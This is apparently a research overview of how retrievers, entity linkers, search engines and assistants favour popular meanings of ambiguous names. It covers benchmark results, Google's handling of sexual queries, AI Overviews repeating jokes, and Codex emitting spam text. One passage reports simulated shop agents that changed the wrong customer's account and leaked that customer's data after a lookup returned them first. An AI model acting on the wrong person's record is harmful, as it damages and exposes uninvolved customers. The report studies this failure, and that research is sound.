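To test whether later stages widened the gap, the researchers trained other models to answer from the articles. For questions about things, a model given the correct article scored 85.1 on the head and 81.8 on the tail. With 20 articles chosen by DPR, it scored 31.3 and 20.4, so most of the gap came from retrieval. Seven volunteers also chose between three articles for about 120 questions. They picked the right article 100% of the time for questions about people and 97.9% for questions about things. The best retrievers scored 79.6% and 74.1% on the same choices.

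The AmbER tests used Wikipedia as the index, which normally has one main article per person or thing, so the results largely leave out the advantage a popular reading gets on the web from having more pages. The gap on the web could be wider. The queries are also somewhat artificial. For example, Wikidata lists "The Big Cactus" as another name for the basketball player Shaquille O'Neal, so the templates could produce a question about which sport The Big Cactus played.

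### Rare subjects and newer embedding models

DPR's trouble with obscure people doesn't depend on shared names. In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) wrote plain questions about 24 kinds of fact, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?", and checked whether the first 20 passages retrieved contained the answer. DPR succeeded on 49.7% of the questions and BM25 on 72.0%. But on Natural Questions, a standard question set DPR had trained on, DPR succeeded on 80.1% and BM25 on 64.4%.

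When Sciavolino and colleagues sorted subjects by the number of Wikipedia links to them, DPR did well on the most common subjects and quickly got worse on rarer ones. BM25 was less sensitive to rarity, presumably because an unusual name is an excellent search term for a retriever that only matches words.

Rarity was only part of the cause. The researchers trained DPR further on up to 8,000 birthplace questions that had no words in common with the test facts. Its accuracy on birthplaces rose from 25.4% to 73.9%, close to BM25's 75.3%, although its training had not included the people in the test. Retraining only the passage encoder gave 72.8%, compared with 45.4% for the question encoder alone, so the main weakness was in how DPR encoded passages. The extra training also lowered DPR's accuracy on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%.

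Newer models have closed most of this gap. Yamada, Ri and colleagues (2025) ran several of them on the same test in *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers*.

| Retriever | Sciavolino's questions | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 71.2% | 59.1% |
| DPR | 56.8% | 79.3% |
| gte-base | 70.8% | 77.0% |
| bge-base | 71.0% | 82.3% |
| e5-base | 72.4% | 86.2% |
| bge-base with added entity knowledge | 76.8% | 82.4% |

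The newer dense models roughly match BM25 on rare subjects and beat it easily on ordinary questions. The last row is the team's method, which looks up names in a dictionary and gives the retriever a vector for each thing the name could refer to. For "Apple", it supplies vectors for both the company and the fruit, and the rest of the question determines how much weight each gets. The 5.8-point gain suggests that the ordinary models still lacked information about some subjects. But these tests cover rare subjects in general, so a model could improve on them without getting better at telling namesakes apart.

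A different problem is that, as dense retrievers learn more about the world, they may increasingly favour passages containing the answer to which their underlying language model already assigns a high probability. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested for this bias in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, using pairs of sentences about the same subject that differed only in the answer. They separately measured how much more probable one answer was than the other under the language model. In all eight retrievers, a larger advantage in probability went with a higher score for the sentence containing that answer, with correlations ranging from 0.21 for DPR to 0.52 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Embedding.

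The expected answer was normally the true one, so favouring it was often harmless. But the retrievers still favoured the expected answer on questions with several correct answers. The effect was weaker but still present when the sentence containing the expected answer was about a different relation from the one in the question. Avigad and colleagues expect the bias to strengthen as the underlying models learn more, although the larger Qwen3 model showed a slightly weaker correlation (0.47) than the smaller one. They varied the answer to a question, not the person or thing it was about, so they did not test whether the same mechanism draws a search for "Velmouth" towards the film.

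*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that dense retrievers score a document higher when it uses exactly the same form of a name as the query, such as "NYC" in both rather than "New York City" in one. This could put a namesake at a disadvantage if pages usually give its name in a fuller form than the query does.

### ShadowLink, then and now

The AmbER queries are single questions, while the ShadowLink test, by Provatorova and colleagues, uses passages of text to test whether entity linkers can identify an overshadowed entity from its context. The researchers took passages averaging about 29 words from web pages that Wikipedia cites. They avoided Wikipedia's own text because many linkers had trained on it. They then replaced each full name with one that several entities share, so John Smith and Paul Smith both became "Smith".

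The main comparison covers 904 shared names, each with one popular and one overshadowed entity, with popularity measured by the number of links from other Wikipedia pages. A control group contains 904 rare entities that mostly have unambiguous names. The researchers tested eight linkers and reported F-scores, which combine the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of all names it links correctly. AIDA scored highest on overshadowed entities, at 0.35. Two newer linkers, GENRE and REL, scored 0.26 and 0.21 on overshadowed entities but 0.93 and 0.91 on the control group. For these two linkers, rarity was a serious problem only when the name was shared.

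That is compatible with the findings about DPR because the tasks differ. A linker can often match an unusual name directly to an entry's title, while DPR had to find a passage about an obscure person by comparing vectors.

The passages usually contained enough information to identify the entity. Two people examined 91 of them, found 77 clear enough to judge, and scored about 0.95 on both popular and overshadowed entities.

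The seven uninformative sentences described earlier showed which entity each linker chose by default, so the researchers could check whether its errors came from repeating that choice. REL gave a wrong answer for 78.8% of the overshadowed entities, and in 50.9% of cases the wrong answer was its default. AIDA was wrong 59.3% of the time, but its default accounted for only 20.0%. The researchers concluded that most errors come from these defaults, which holds for REL, GENRE and a linker called WAT, but not for AIDA.

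GENRE's defaults weren't always the popular entity either. When it returned its default on passages about popular entities, it was wrong about twice as often as right. Shortening the names may have contributed, since a bare "Smith" could also match an entry about the surname. Still, *Musical Heritage Historical Entity Linking* (2025) found in other texts that GENRE and its multilingual version favoured popular entities more than other linkers did, while ReFinED, designed with rare entities in mind, favoured them least.

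By 2026, the best systems had nearly closed the gap on ShadowLink. In *Select, Don't Train*, Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026) used a retriever to propose 16 candidates and a language model to choose among their descriptions. The table compares their scores with those from 2021. All F-scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | Overshadowed | Popular | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| REL (2021) | 21 | 54 | 33 |
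| AIDA (2021) | 35 | 56 | 21 |
| Wikipedia search + GPT-5.4-mini | 59.7 | 79.6 | 19.9 |
| BM25 + GPT-5.4-mini | 74.8 | 86.8 | 12.0 |
| VERBALIZED (dense retriever alone) | 66.3 | 65.9 | −0.4 |
| VERBALIZED + GPT-5.4-mini | 83.8 | 84.8 | 1.0 |

The systems drew their candidates from different lists, so the comparison across years is rough. But the improvement is too large for the different lists to explain, and it didn't depend on one language model. Qwen3-32B, an open model, scored 84.0 and 84.5 with the same dense retriever.

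VERBALIZED, which compares a vector for the name in its context with vectors for descriptions of the candidates, had almost no gap between popular and overshadowed entities, even without a language model. Dense retrieval therefore needn't favour popular namesakes if its training suits the task. Wikipedia's search engine received only the shared name. It ranked the popular entity first 35.2% of the time and the overshadowed one 6.4% of the time, but its first 16 results included the correct entry in 93.6% and 82.5% of cases, respectively. A model that looked beyond the first result would usually have had the correct entry available.

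Some of the bias toward popular entities remains. With BM25 candidates, Mistral-Nemo, a smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned, scored 80.3 on popular entities and 55.8 on overshadowed ones. Polat and colleagues also examined 30 cases from a different test in which their systems disagreed. In several of these, GPT-5.4-mini chose England the country, although the text clearly described a football match and the national team was among the candidates.

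ShadowLink is also in English and measures popularity by links alone. *Think Before You Link* (Pengpun, Khanuja and Neubig, 2026) covers names in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Tamil and Vietnamese texts paired with images. A leading model identified 81.1% of them overall. Its accuracy was 37.7 percentage points lower on the 5% with the fewest page views and 37.0 points lower on the 5% with the fewest facts in Wikidata. But the sets of rare entities found by different measures overlapped by only 37% on average, so a test based on page views would miss many of the failures.

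The researchers' own system, which searches Wikipedia repeatedly and reasons about what it finds, reached 87.9% accuracy overall and gained up to 23.3 points on the rarest entities. Reasoning alone did not significantly improve results on rare entities, while searching alone helped with them but could lower accuracy on the full test. Failed retrieval caused 72% of the remaining errors.

### Documents about several namesakes

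A retriever that works well can also return pages about several people with the same name, which the language model must then tell apart. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) tested this with names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages. Each question applied to at least two namesakes and had a different answer for each. The models received up to five short documents, and a complete answer had to pair every namesake in them with the right fact.

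One question was when Senator Grundy served in the US Senate. Felix Grundy served in the 1830s and Joseph Grundy in 1929 and 1930. GPT-4 listed both correctly. GPT-3.5 gave Felix's dates without specifying which Grundy they belonged to, and the smaller Llama 2 model merged the two men into one senator who had served twice. This resembles what happened to the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, except that each fact in the Grundy answer was true of a Senator Grundy.

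GPT-4 gave complete answers to about 38% of the questions and Mistral to about 33%. Showing them two worked examples raised these figures to 58% and 43%. The models could usually find the fact when they had only one of the documents, so the difficulty was handling several namesakes together. Some larger models did worse than smaller ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that more stored knowledge may bias a model towards one answer, but they didn't test this.

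They also tried replacing the chosen documents with the first five from a dense retriever. The questions averaged 2.9 answers, but on average only 1.2 of the five retrieved documents were among those originally chosen. GPT-4's score for pairing namesakes with facts fell from 0.47 to 0.27. The retriever had presumably missed much of the information about the other namesakes.

AmbigDocs doesn't vary how many documents support each answer, which is how corpus share would affect the results. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) varied this number in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, using 500 queries built from AmbigDocs. Each query had one to three correct answers, and each answer had one to three supporting documents. The queries also came with up to two documents containing false information and up to two irrelevant ones. The best ordinary system, using Llama 3.3 with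 70 billion parameters, got an exact-match score of only 32.6 out of 100.

All the ordinary systems did worse as the number of documents per answer became more uneven. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that extra pages about one namesake can keep another out of an answer, even when the model receives pages about both. Wang and colleagues reduced the drop, but did not eliminate it, by giving each document to a separate copy of the model and having the copies debate. The models they tested date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

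Retrieving the wrong person's record can do more harm when an assistant can act on it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a simulated shop in which two customers matched the same lookup. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, agents changed that customer's account and leaked their data. Showing the agents every match made both errors less common. The order of the results caused these errors, not popularity, but a search engine that lists popular namesakes first could cause the same errors.

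### Accuracy on namesakes and what users mean

Newer systems have clearly narrowed the gap, at least when the text around a name identifies the right namesake. The evidence is strongest for entity linking. Progress on ordinary retrieval is less certain, because none of the newer studies described here uses current embedding models to repeat the AmbER comparison between head and tail entities.

All of these tests fix the right answer in advance, so they can show that a system fails on rare readings but not how many users the failures affect. On the AmbER questions about things, for instance, BLINK had a smaller gap between head and tail than DPR because it scored 2.7 points higher on the tail and 4.5 points lower on the head. If people's questions were otherwise like those in the test, DPR would get more of them right whenever over 37.5% concerned the most popular namesake. A developer who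 chose the retriever with the smaller gap could easily end up with more wrong results.

Removing the clue from the question doesn't solve this. The questions in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) are based on the AmbER groups but contain only the shared name. A question about "Billy Preston" that could apply to either the musician or the basketball player counts as ambiguous, even if nearly everyone who asks it means the musician.

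## Cases from deployed search engines and assistants

Unlike laboratory tests, cases from products in everyday use involve real users. But outsiders see only the results, so they have to infer the cause from what the company says and what it changes.

### The French word for "lesbian"

In June 2019, Google searches for *lesbienne*, French for "lesbian", returned pornography ahead of anything informative. The French news site Numerama reported this while Google was showing a Pride month banner on searches for related words. According to Gizmodo, Google had removed the banner for *lesbienne* but kept it for the French words for transgender and queer, whose results began with informative pages.

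The Twitter account @SEO_lesbienne campaigned for a change. Its spokesperson, Fanchon Mayaudon-Nehlig, told Dazed that she started the hashtag after her wife made her realise how ashamed she was to say the word "lesbian" in public. She also remembered typing it into Google as a teenager questioning her orientation, and being unprepared for the pornographic sites that came up.

Numerama asked Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search quality, about the results. He called them "terrible" and said that Google knew of similar problems in many languages. He compared the case to searches for "girl" and "teen", where Google had tried to promote the non-pornographic meaning when there was a reason to read the word that way. He warned that such changes "take time".

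The fix took a few weeks. On July 18, both the campaign and Numerama reported that "lesbienne" now brought up results like those for other LGBT terms (Metro Weekly, 2019). The campaign's screenshot showed the Wikipedia article at the top (The Daily Dot, 2019). Google made no announcement at the time, but its search liaison, Danny Sullivan, later confirmed that it had updated its algorithm in mid-July (Goodwin, *Google Algo Update Removes Porn from Lesbian & More Search Results*).

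#### How far the fix extended

Accounts of what Google changed conflict. PinkNews' *Google France changes algorithm for ‘lesbian’ search term to show less porn* describes a change in France that affected one French search term. A Google spokesperson similarly told Gizmodo that the problem and the fix applied only to "lesbienne", not to the English word.

The Next Web's *Google tweaks algorithm to show less porn when searching for ‘lesbian’ content* (2019) describes a change to English searches that reduced the pornography shown for "lesbian". The article says that a month earlier, the same search had produced "a wall of pornographic imagery". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Algorithm Tweaked To Show Less Porn For Lesbian, Teen* (2019) reports that the change also affected searches for "teen" and "school girl".

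The English version looks like a mistake in retelling. Search Engine Roundtable cites The Next Web, which cites a PinkNews article about France. The Next Web includes a screenshot of clean results for "lesbians", but it was taken after the update, so it doesn't show what the results were before. The list probably includes "teen" because Nayak had mentioned it as an earlier problem.

Still, the fix probably covered more than one word. The same spokesperson told Gizmodo that Google had developed a solution for "entire classes of queries", and that other terms with innocent interpretations had also been returning explicit results. The two statements are compatible if the update changed many searches but not the English search for "lesbian". Gizmodo didn't name the other terms.

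#### The likelier cause

Google never explained why pornography ranked so high for this word. A lack of suitable pages is an unlikely cause, because such pages, including the Wikipedia article, took over the results within weeks of the complaints. Popularity is a more plausible cause, because pornographic sites make heavy use of ordinary words as labels, and links and clicks may have raised their pages further.

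Whether this was skew depends on what people who typed the word wanted, and the news reports include no figures on that. If most of them wanted pornography, the old results matched their intentions and the new ones don't.

### What Google tells its raters

Nayak's description of the fix resembles a rule that Google already had in writing. Google pays people, called raters, to judge search results using a manual. The September 2025 edition, *General Guidelines*, sorts the possible meanings of a query by how many users have each one in mind. It uses the queries "apple" and "mercury" as examples, both for English-speaking users in the United States.

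| Interpretation | Who has it in mind | [apple] | [mercury] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant | Most users | Computer company | None |
| Common | Many or some users | Fruit | Planet, chemical element |
| Reasonable minor | Fewer users, but worth including | None shown | Insurance company, boat engine company |
| Unlikely minor | Very few users | City | British aircraft from the Second World War |

A "no chance" interpretation is one that almost no user would have in mind, such as an overheated pet for the query [hot dog].

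These categories describe intent share in words instead of percentages. The definitions don't use the number of web pages about each meaning, but that number can still influence a rater's decision. Raters use their knowledge of the local culture and research on the web to work out what a query means. Google warns them not to rely on its own top results, because those results may leave out some of the query's meanings. A rater who looks elsewhere online no longer depends on those results but still sees only what people have chosen to write about.

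Raters also have to allow for time and place. A search for [George Bush] meant the 41st president in 1994 and the 43rd in 2004. The dominant meaning of [iphone] changes with each new model. Near Austin, Texas, [verbena] could refer to a popular restaurant or a plant, but in Flint, Michigan, it means only the plant.

Google wants a mixture of results for a query like [mercury]. Its raters should give a very helpful page the second-highest mark, "Highly Meets", if it suits any reasonable interpretation, including a minor one. A good page about the boat engine company can score as well as a good page about the planet. A page doesn't lose marks for serving a smaller group of users unless that group is tiny, so scores don't exactly follow the share of users who intend each meaning.

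One example of overshadowing in the manual is the query [lewis county non emergency number]. A page with the county's emergency number is not a reasonable result, however well it matches the other words. Google tells raters to pay attention to important words such as "non emergency" because people get frustrated when results don't match those words.

#### What the ratings do

According to Google's overview of its rater programme, raters often compare two sets of results for the same query, one from the current version of Google and one from a version with a proposed change. Their ratings also give Google examples of helpful and unhelpful results, which it uses to improve the search engine. Google states that no single rating can directly change where a page appears, and that people could never rate every page on the web individually.

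The influence on rankings is therefore indirect but potentially large. If raters consistently give one kind of page failing ratings, a proposed change that demotes those pages will do well in the comparison, which gives Google a reason to adopt it. In May 2026, Google's John Mueller repeated that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking". Search Engine Roundtable (2026), which reported his remark, added that they are a guide to the pages Google wants to rank.

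Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, dated May 16, 2019, already had a section on queries with a possible pornographic meaning, but Google's search engine was still returning pornography for "lesbienne" that June.

The September 2025 edition also has examples of how to rate AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) notes that these examples resemble the existing ones for other kinds of direct answers. The same judgments about meaning can thus affect both which pages Google lists and what its language model writes.

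### Words with a possible pornographic meaning

Google's rule is that the dominant meaning is the one most users have in mind, but it departs from this rule for sexual words. The table gives the rating that raters should assign to a pornographic page.

| What the query suggests | Google's examples | Rating for a pornographic page |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly not seeking pornography | [girls], [wives], [gay people], [cheerleaders] | Fails to Meet |
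| Possibly seeking pornography | [breast], [sex] | Fails to Meet |
| Clearly seeking pornography | [cheerleader porn], [anime sex pictures] | Depends on how well it fits the query |

The middle row is unusual because raters must treat the non-pornographic meaning as dominant "even though some or many users may be looking for porn". For [breasts], a page about anatomy or health can earn "Highly Meets", while a pornographic page gets the lowest mark, below what a page for a reasonable minor interpretation of [mercury] would get.

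This rule departs from corpus share because the number of pornographic pages that use the word makes no difference. It also deliberately departs from intent share, since it applies even if Google knows that many users want pornography. The manual's introduction states the principle more broadly, in a sentence that says sexually explicit results are appropriate only if the wording makes clear that the person wants them and has no other reasonable interpretation. Google's *General Guidelines* (2024), an edition hosted on the company's own site, contains the same sentence.

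#### The case for the rule

The main argument is that showing pornography to somebody who wanted health information is worse than showing a page about anatomy to somebody who wanted pornography. Google calls uninvited pornography "a very bad experience for many users". Somebody who wanted pornography can add a word and search again, but somebody who wanted health information has already seen the pictures.

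A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that seeing unwanted pornography is h times as bad as failing to get pornography one wanted, and that the system has to choose one meaning. The non-pornographic meaning then does less harm as long as the share of users who want pornography is below:

> h ÷ (h + 1)

If both mistakes are equally bad, h is 1 and the limit is 50%, which means choosing the more common meaning. If h is 9, the limit is 90%, so a system could serve people well by choosing a meaning that only 15% of them had in mind. Showing a mixture of results works for [mercury] but doesn't solve the problem here, because a single explicit result may cause the harm.

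Measurements of what people want may also be biased. Someone who has learned that a word brings up pornography may stop using it to look for anything else. Pornography would then account for a larger share of the logged searches for that word than if the results had been clean from the start, and a system that followed the logs would perpetuate the bias.

#### The case against it

Unlike the formula, the rule sets no numerical limit. If 95% of users wanted pornography and h were 9, showing it would do less harm than leaving it out, but the rule would still forbid it unless Google classified the query as clearly pornographic. The manual doesn't specify how large a majority that classification requires. Raters decide from the wording and their sense of local standards, so two careful raters could classify the same word differently.

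Google also can't tell from the ratings how many people the rule disappoints if raters must give a pornographic page the lowest mark whatever users want. It would have to get that information elsewhere, for example from how often people rephrase their search. A company could also decide in private which meaning should prevail for words whose acceptable meaning is much more disputed, and users couldn't easily notice.

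The objection about transparency seems stronger than the one about the missing limit. Adding a word like "porn" to a query takes a moment, so each disappointed user loses little, even if there are many of them. Google has published the rule, but it is on page 145 of a manual for raters, which few of the people it affects are likely to have read.

### "Black girls" in search and advertising

In 2012, Safiya Noble, later a professor at UCLA, wrote an article for *Bitch* magazine about searches for "Black girls". For years she had asked her students to try the search on Google, and pornographic sites had filled the top results, while "White girls" produced tamer ones. She argued that such results further degraded women whom the media already maligned for their identities. Google soon fixed the search without an official statement.

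Eight years later, The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology, found the same association in Google's Keyword Planner, a tool advertisers use to choose which search terms their ads will appear beside. Given "Black girls", it suggested 435 terms, and Google's own filter flagged 203 of them (47%) as "adult ideas". Many of the other 232 would also have led to pornography. The suggestions for "Latina girls", "Asian girls" and boys of the same ethnicities were mostly pornographic too. "White girls" and "White boys" returned no suggestions.

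Google's spokesperson, Suzanne Blackburn, called the language offensive and said that a filter had not worked as intended. The company then appears to have blocked suggestions for any combination of a race or ethnicity with "girls" or "boys". This removed the pornographic suggestions, but a business that wanted to reach young Black women now got no suggestions at all.

LaToya Shambo, who runs the marketing firm Black Girl Digital, told The Markup that the underlying cause was missing content. Pornography companies had produced more pages that Google could associate with the phrase than anyone else had, she said, and there was "just not enough editorial content". Blackburn, also quoted by The Markup, agreed in general terms that biases on the web can enter Google's systems.

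Noble replied that there had been many online Black communities, but search engines hadn't reflected how they represented themselves. The speed of Google's fix to ordinary search supports her view that the content existed, since Google can't promote pages that don't exist. Shambo could still be right that pornographic pages far outnumbered pages from those communities. In that case, frequency would be the main cause, and a search engine that gave less weight to quantity could have avoided the problem.

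The Keyword Planner's results are harder to diagnose because its suggestions might reflect what people search for as well as what publishers write. The best clue is that it returned nothing for the two phrases about White children and teenagers. Pornographers surely use "White girls" as well, so a tool based only on frequency should have suggested something. Somebody had probably blocked those two phrases earlier and left the others alone. Google did not explain the difference.

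In 2019, the actress Natalie Morales tweeted that a search for "Latina teen" had shown her nothing but pornography, as Reuters reported in March 2022. That month, Google announced that BERT, a language model it used to interpret queries, had reduced "unexpected shocking results" by 30% in a year. BERT was especially effective for searches related to ethnicity, sexual orientation and gender.

BERT was meant to estimate whether users actually wanted explicit content, whereas the rule for raters sets intent aside for ambiguous words. The 30% reduction is relative, and Google's announcement gives no starting level. If eight of the first ten results for a search had been explicit, a 30% reduction would have left between five and six.

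### Jokes in Google's AI Overviews

Google introduced AI Overviews to American users in May 2024, and people soon shared absurd examples. One recommended eating a small rock every day, and another suggested putting non-toxic glue on pizza to stop the cheese from sliding off. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 traced the first to The Onion, a satirical newspaper, and the second to a Reddit post. Fortune (2024) describes a third, which presented running with scissors as a cardio exercise that could "improve your pores".

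Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, responded at the end of the month in a Google blog post, *AI Overviews*. She said that some of the circulating screenshots were fake but accepted that others were real. Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat, and hardly any serious page discussed the question. She called this a "data void", meaning a topic with little good content. The Onion's article filled it, and a site connected with geological software had republished the article, according to the fuller quotation in Pixel Envy's *Google Comments on Its Sloppy Summaries*.

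Reid's explanation fits the rock example well. Missing content is a more likely cause than frequency, because a single joke and its copy were enough to produce the answer. The geological site may have made matters worse by republishing the joke outside the newspaper, which readers know to be satirical.

It fits the pizza example less well. Cooks write a lot about pizza, so serious advice about cheese was presumably available. Perhaps few cooks mention cheese sliding off, which would make the Reddit post an unusually close match for the question. But the system also failed to recognise a joke that most readers would have noticed, and more recipes online wouldn't necessarily have fixed that.

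Google's system interpreted both requests correctly. It took the question to be about eating rocks, just as it took the search for Ashley MacIsaac to be about the fiddler, but it misinterpreted the page. The summary left out The Onion's name, which an ordinary list of results would have shown beside the article, allowing the reader to judge it accordingly.

#### Googlebombs

Fortune compares these errors to Googlebombs, a prank from Google's early years. Many people would agree to link to a page using a particular word or phrase. Google treated link text as evidence of what a page was about, so it ranked the page highly for those words. A search for "poodle" returned the official page of Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, and "dangerous cult" returned the Church of Scientology's website. In 2007, Google changed its algorithm to prevent this.

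The resemblance is limited, because The Onion's writers weren't trying to influence Google. But the poodle search is a clearer example of skew than anything in AI Overviews. Nearly everyone who typed "poodle" presumably wanted the dog. The pranksters made the word appear more often in links to Blair's page, which changed the search results but not what users meant by the word. The cause was manipulation, which works much like spam even when the motive is political rather than commercial.

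### Chinese gambling text in Codex

In February 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, began reporting that it inserted Chinese gambling and pornographic phrases into its output. *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output* (Ryan_Rosztoczy1, 2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, included 天天中彩票, a lottery app's name meaning roughly "win the lottery every day", and a phrase advertising free adult videos. The user noticed the text only because OpenAI's system flagged one of the responses.

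The phrases tended to appear when the model was trying to use a tool, such as one that edits a file or runs a command. To do this, the model writes the tool's name followed by data in a fixed format, and other software reads the message and carries it out. The model put a gambling phrase where part of that message should have been, so the software couldn't recognise the instruction. The tool didn't run, and the garbled text reached the user.

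Other reports widened the picture:

- A user who works mainly in Japanese saw a lottery phrase with GPT-5.3-Codex but not when repeating the task with the 5.2 version. It appeared only when the conversation was long.
- In *Is ChatGPT hacked*, a developer described the same fault in GPT-5.2's chat model, with no web search involved. One response repeated itself until the developer restarted the server. *Is ChatGPT hacked* also mentions that the fault stopped after the developer removed two settings that restricted the use of tools.
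- A company whose software updates insurance records reported the problem with GPT-5.4 in *5.4 API Chinese Characters shown in responses during tool calls*.
- Someone using Codex for scheduled tasks found unrelated Chinese text after an automatic message. A reply in *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text* claimed that models from Google and other companies did the same, but offered no examples.

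Users were still reporting this problem, or a similar one, late in the year. The index of the OpenAI Developer Community (2026) lists a discussion, active on November 27, about an automatically generated chat title that ended with a Chinese gambling phrase.

In the original discussion, OpenAI's support staff confirmed that they could see the Chinese characters. They asked whether other models also produced them and later requested the IDs of affected requests, but they didn't offer a cause. Users suggested several, including a security breach, covert advertising and a training set full of spam. One user, writing from China, blamed spam from online lotteries, which are illegal on the mainland.

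Spam is by far the most likely source of the words, given how much of it Zhang and colleagues found in Chinese web text. Advertising is implausible because a broken command in a programmer's file would be a strange place for an advertisement, and OpenAI has no obvious reason to promote illegal lotteries.

But spam doesn't explain why the phrases appeared at that point in a message. In one log, the word "Commentary" appears beside a tool's name, apparently as a label for the message. Elsewhere in the same log, the label is a Telugu word for "comment" with the English ending "-ary". The Japanese-speaking user's log has the Armenian word for "commentary" next to the lottery phrase. The model seems to have picked the wrong tokens when writing a fixed label, and some of those tokens happened to have the right meaning in another language.

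Gambling phrases could enter in the same way. If the newer models' vocabulary, like GPT-4o's, has single tokens for many of these phrases, a small error in predicting the label might select one. In *Is ChatGPT hacked*, the developer also reports that ChatGPT treated the Chinese phrases as gibberish, while Google's Gemini translated them easily. GPT-4o had the same difficulty in the earlier tests of polluted tokens.

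On the other hand, the phrases often combine sensibly, such as a lottery brand followed by the word for "withdrawal" or "official website". This suggests that the model learned something from spam pages, unless each combination is a single token. OpenAI could settle the question by checking how often each phrase occurs in the models' training text.

The reports are evidence that spam can remain in a model and reappear in unrelated work, but they don't show that it changes how the model interprets a request. The users asked for ordinary programming tasks, and the model generally chose a suitable tool before garbling the message. A test for skew would have to give the same models a phrase with both a spam meaning and an innocent one, such as 青青草, and check whether they explain it as an app or as grass.

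## What users mean, and how to test a system against it

Whether a default is skewed depends on what people mean by a request, which is harder to observe than web text or a system's answers. Each of the several sources of evidence misses some of the people who make the request.

### Where evidence about intent comes from

Search logs are the largest source of evidence about what users mean. *Multiple Approaches to Analysing Query Diversity* (Clough, Sanderson and colleagues, 2009) used a Microsoft log of 14.9 million entries from one month of 2006. The log recorded each query, the time, and the address and rank of any result the person clicked. A click suggests which meaning the person had in mind, but only among the meanings covered by the results on the page.

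A follow-up search can reveal more about what a user meant. Somebody who types "Velmouth" and then "Velmouth town council" evidently meant the town. In the Microsoft log, 17% of queries belonged to such a sequence, with at least two queries in a minute that shared a word. But people who found what they wanted had no reason to search again, so these sequences overcount the meanings that the search engine serves badly.

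Search companies rarely release such logs, but Wikipedia publishes similar public data. Its disambiguation pages list the articles that share a name, and its clickstream dataset counts how often readers go from one page to another. The counts for a disambiguation page show which of the listed articles its readers chose. Wikimedia's *Wikipedia clickstream* documentation describes monthly releases since November 2017, and the *WikiNav* tool turns them into graphs.

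Wikimedia removes from these counts any pair of pages with ten or fewer recorded moves, which can hide rare meanings completely. Bots can also inflate the numbers. The disambiguation page for "Alive" had the fourth-highest count in February 2015, with 2.2 million requests, and Wulczyn, in *Wikipedia Clickstream*, considered this suspicious. The data covers only single moves between pages, and *Wikipedia Reader Navigation* (2022) notes that reconstructing how people search from it requires strong assumptions.

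More importantly, The Signpost (2018) reported that most of Wikipedia's traffic comes from search engines. Someone who clicks a search result for an article about the Velmouth film never sees the disambiguation page, so that page's visitors are probably a poor sample of everyone who types the name.

Studies of assistant conversations cover a different group of users, but so far they have sorted messages by purpose, not by what ambiguous words meant. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. The share of messages seeking information rose from 14% to 24% between July 2024 and July 2025, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). In the same article, David Deming, one of the researchers, calls this use "basically the same thing as Google search". More people are therefore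 asking ChatGPT the kind of question in which a wrong default matters, but the study can't show how often the default is wrong.

The most direct method is to ask people what they meant just after they make a request. This captures people who never click and readings that the system never displays. But it is slow, and some people won't admit to an embarrassing intention. For example, a survey would probably undercount people who typed *lesbienne* to find pornography, while a log would include them.

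### How many requests are ambiguous

Estimates range from about a tenth of queries to more than half, mostly because researchers count different things.

| Study | What it counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Queries that a classifier judged ambiguous | About 16% |
| Clough and colleagues | Queries that could benefit from varied results | At least 9.5–16.2% |
| *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* | Google questions in the AmbigQA dataset that have several interpretations | 58.5% |

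Song, Luo and colleagues (2007), in *Identifying ambiguous queries in web search*, had people label a set of queries as ambiguous or clear and trained a program to do the same for a real search log. The program led to an estimate that 16% of queries were ambiguous. According to the journal version, *Identification of Ambiguous Queries in Web Search*, it classified 87% of the labelled queries correctly, so the estimate could be far off. If the program were wrong 13% of the time on both ambiguous and clear queries, a log with only 4% ambiguous queries would produce an estimate of 16%. If it mostly erred by missing ambiguous queries, the true figure would be above 16%.

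Clough and colleagues instead used two measures of behaviour: how often people reworded a query, and its click entropy. Click entropy is zero when everyone clicks on the same result and rises as clicks spread out. They treated anything above 3 as high. If the logarithms are in base 2, an entropy of 3 is what eight results with equal numbers of clicks would give.

The number of meanings a word has showed almost no correlation with how widely people's clicks spread (−0.02 for meanings in the dictionary database WordNet and 0.07 for those in Wikipedia). "Jaguar" and "bank", two standard examples of ambiguity, had click entropies of only 2.73 and 1.68, perhaps because nearly everyone wanted the same thing or because the search engine offered little else. The researchers also call the entropy of "Java" low, although at 3.73 it is above their own threshold.

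Varied clicks don't always show that people meant different things by a query, either. People interested in a broad topic may click on many different pages about it, and Clough and colleagues found slightly more varied clicks for topics with longer Wikipedia articles.

In *Ambiguous queries*, Sanderson (2008) examined a class of ambiguous words that earlier research had barely explored. He found that these words were common in queries and that conventional search systems couldn't handle them effectively. Test collections contained few such queries, so good scores on the usual tests could have hidden the problem.

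The much higher figure for AmbigQA, 58.5%, comes from real questions people asked Google. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports that the ambiguous questions have three intents on average, each with its own answer. But nearly all users may have the same intent, as with the question about Billy Preston, so the figure is closer to the share of questions that someone could misread than the share that systems often do misread.

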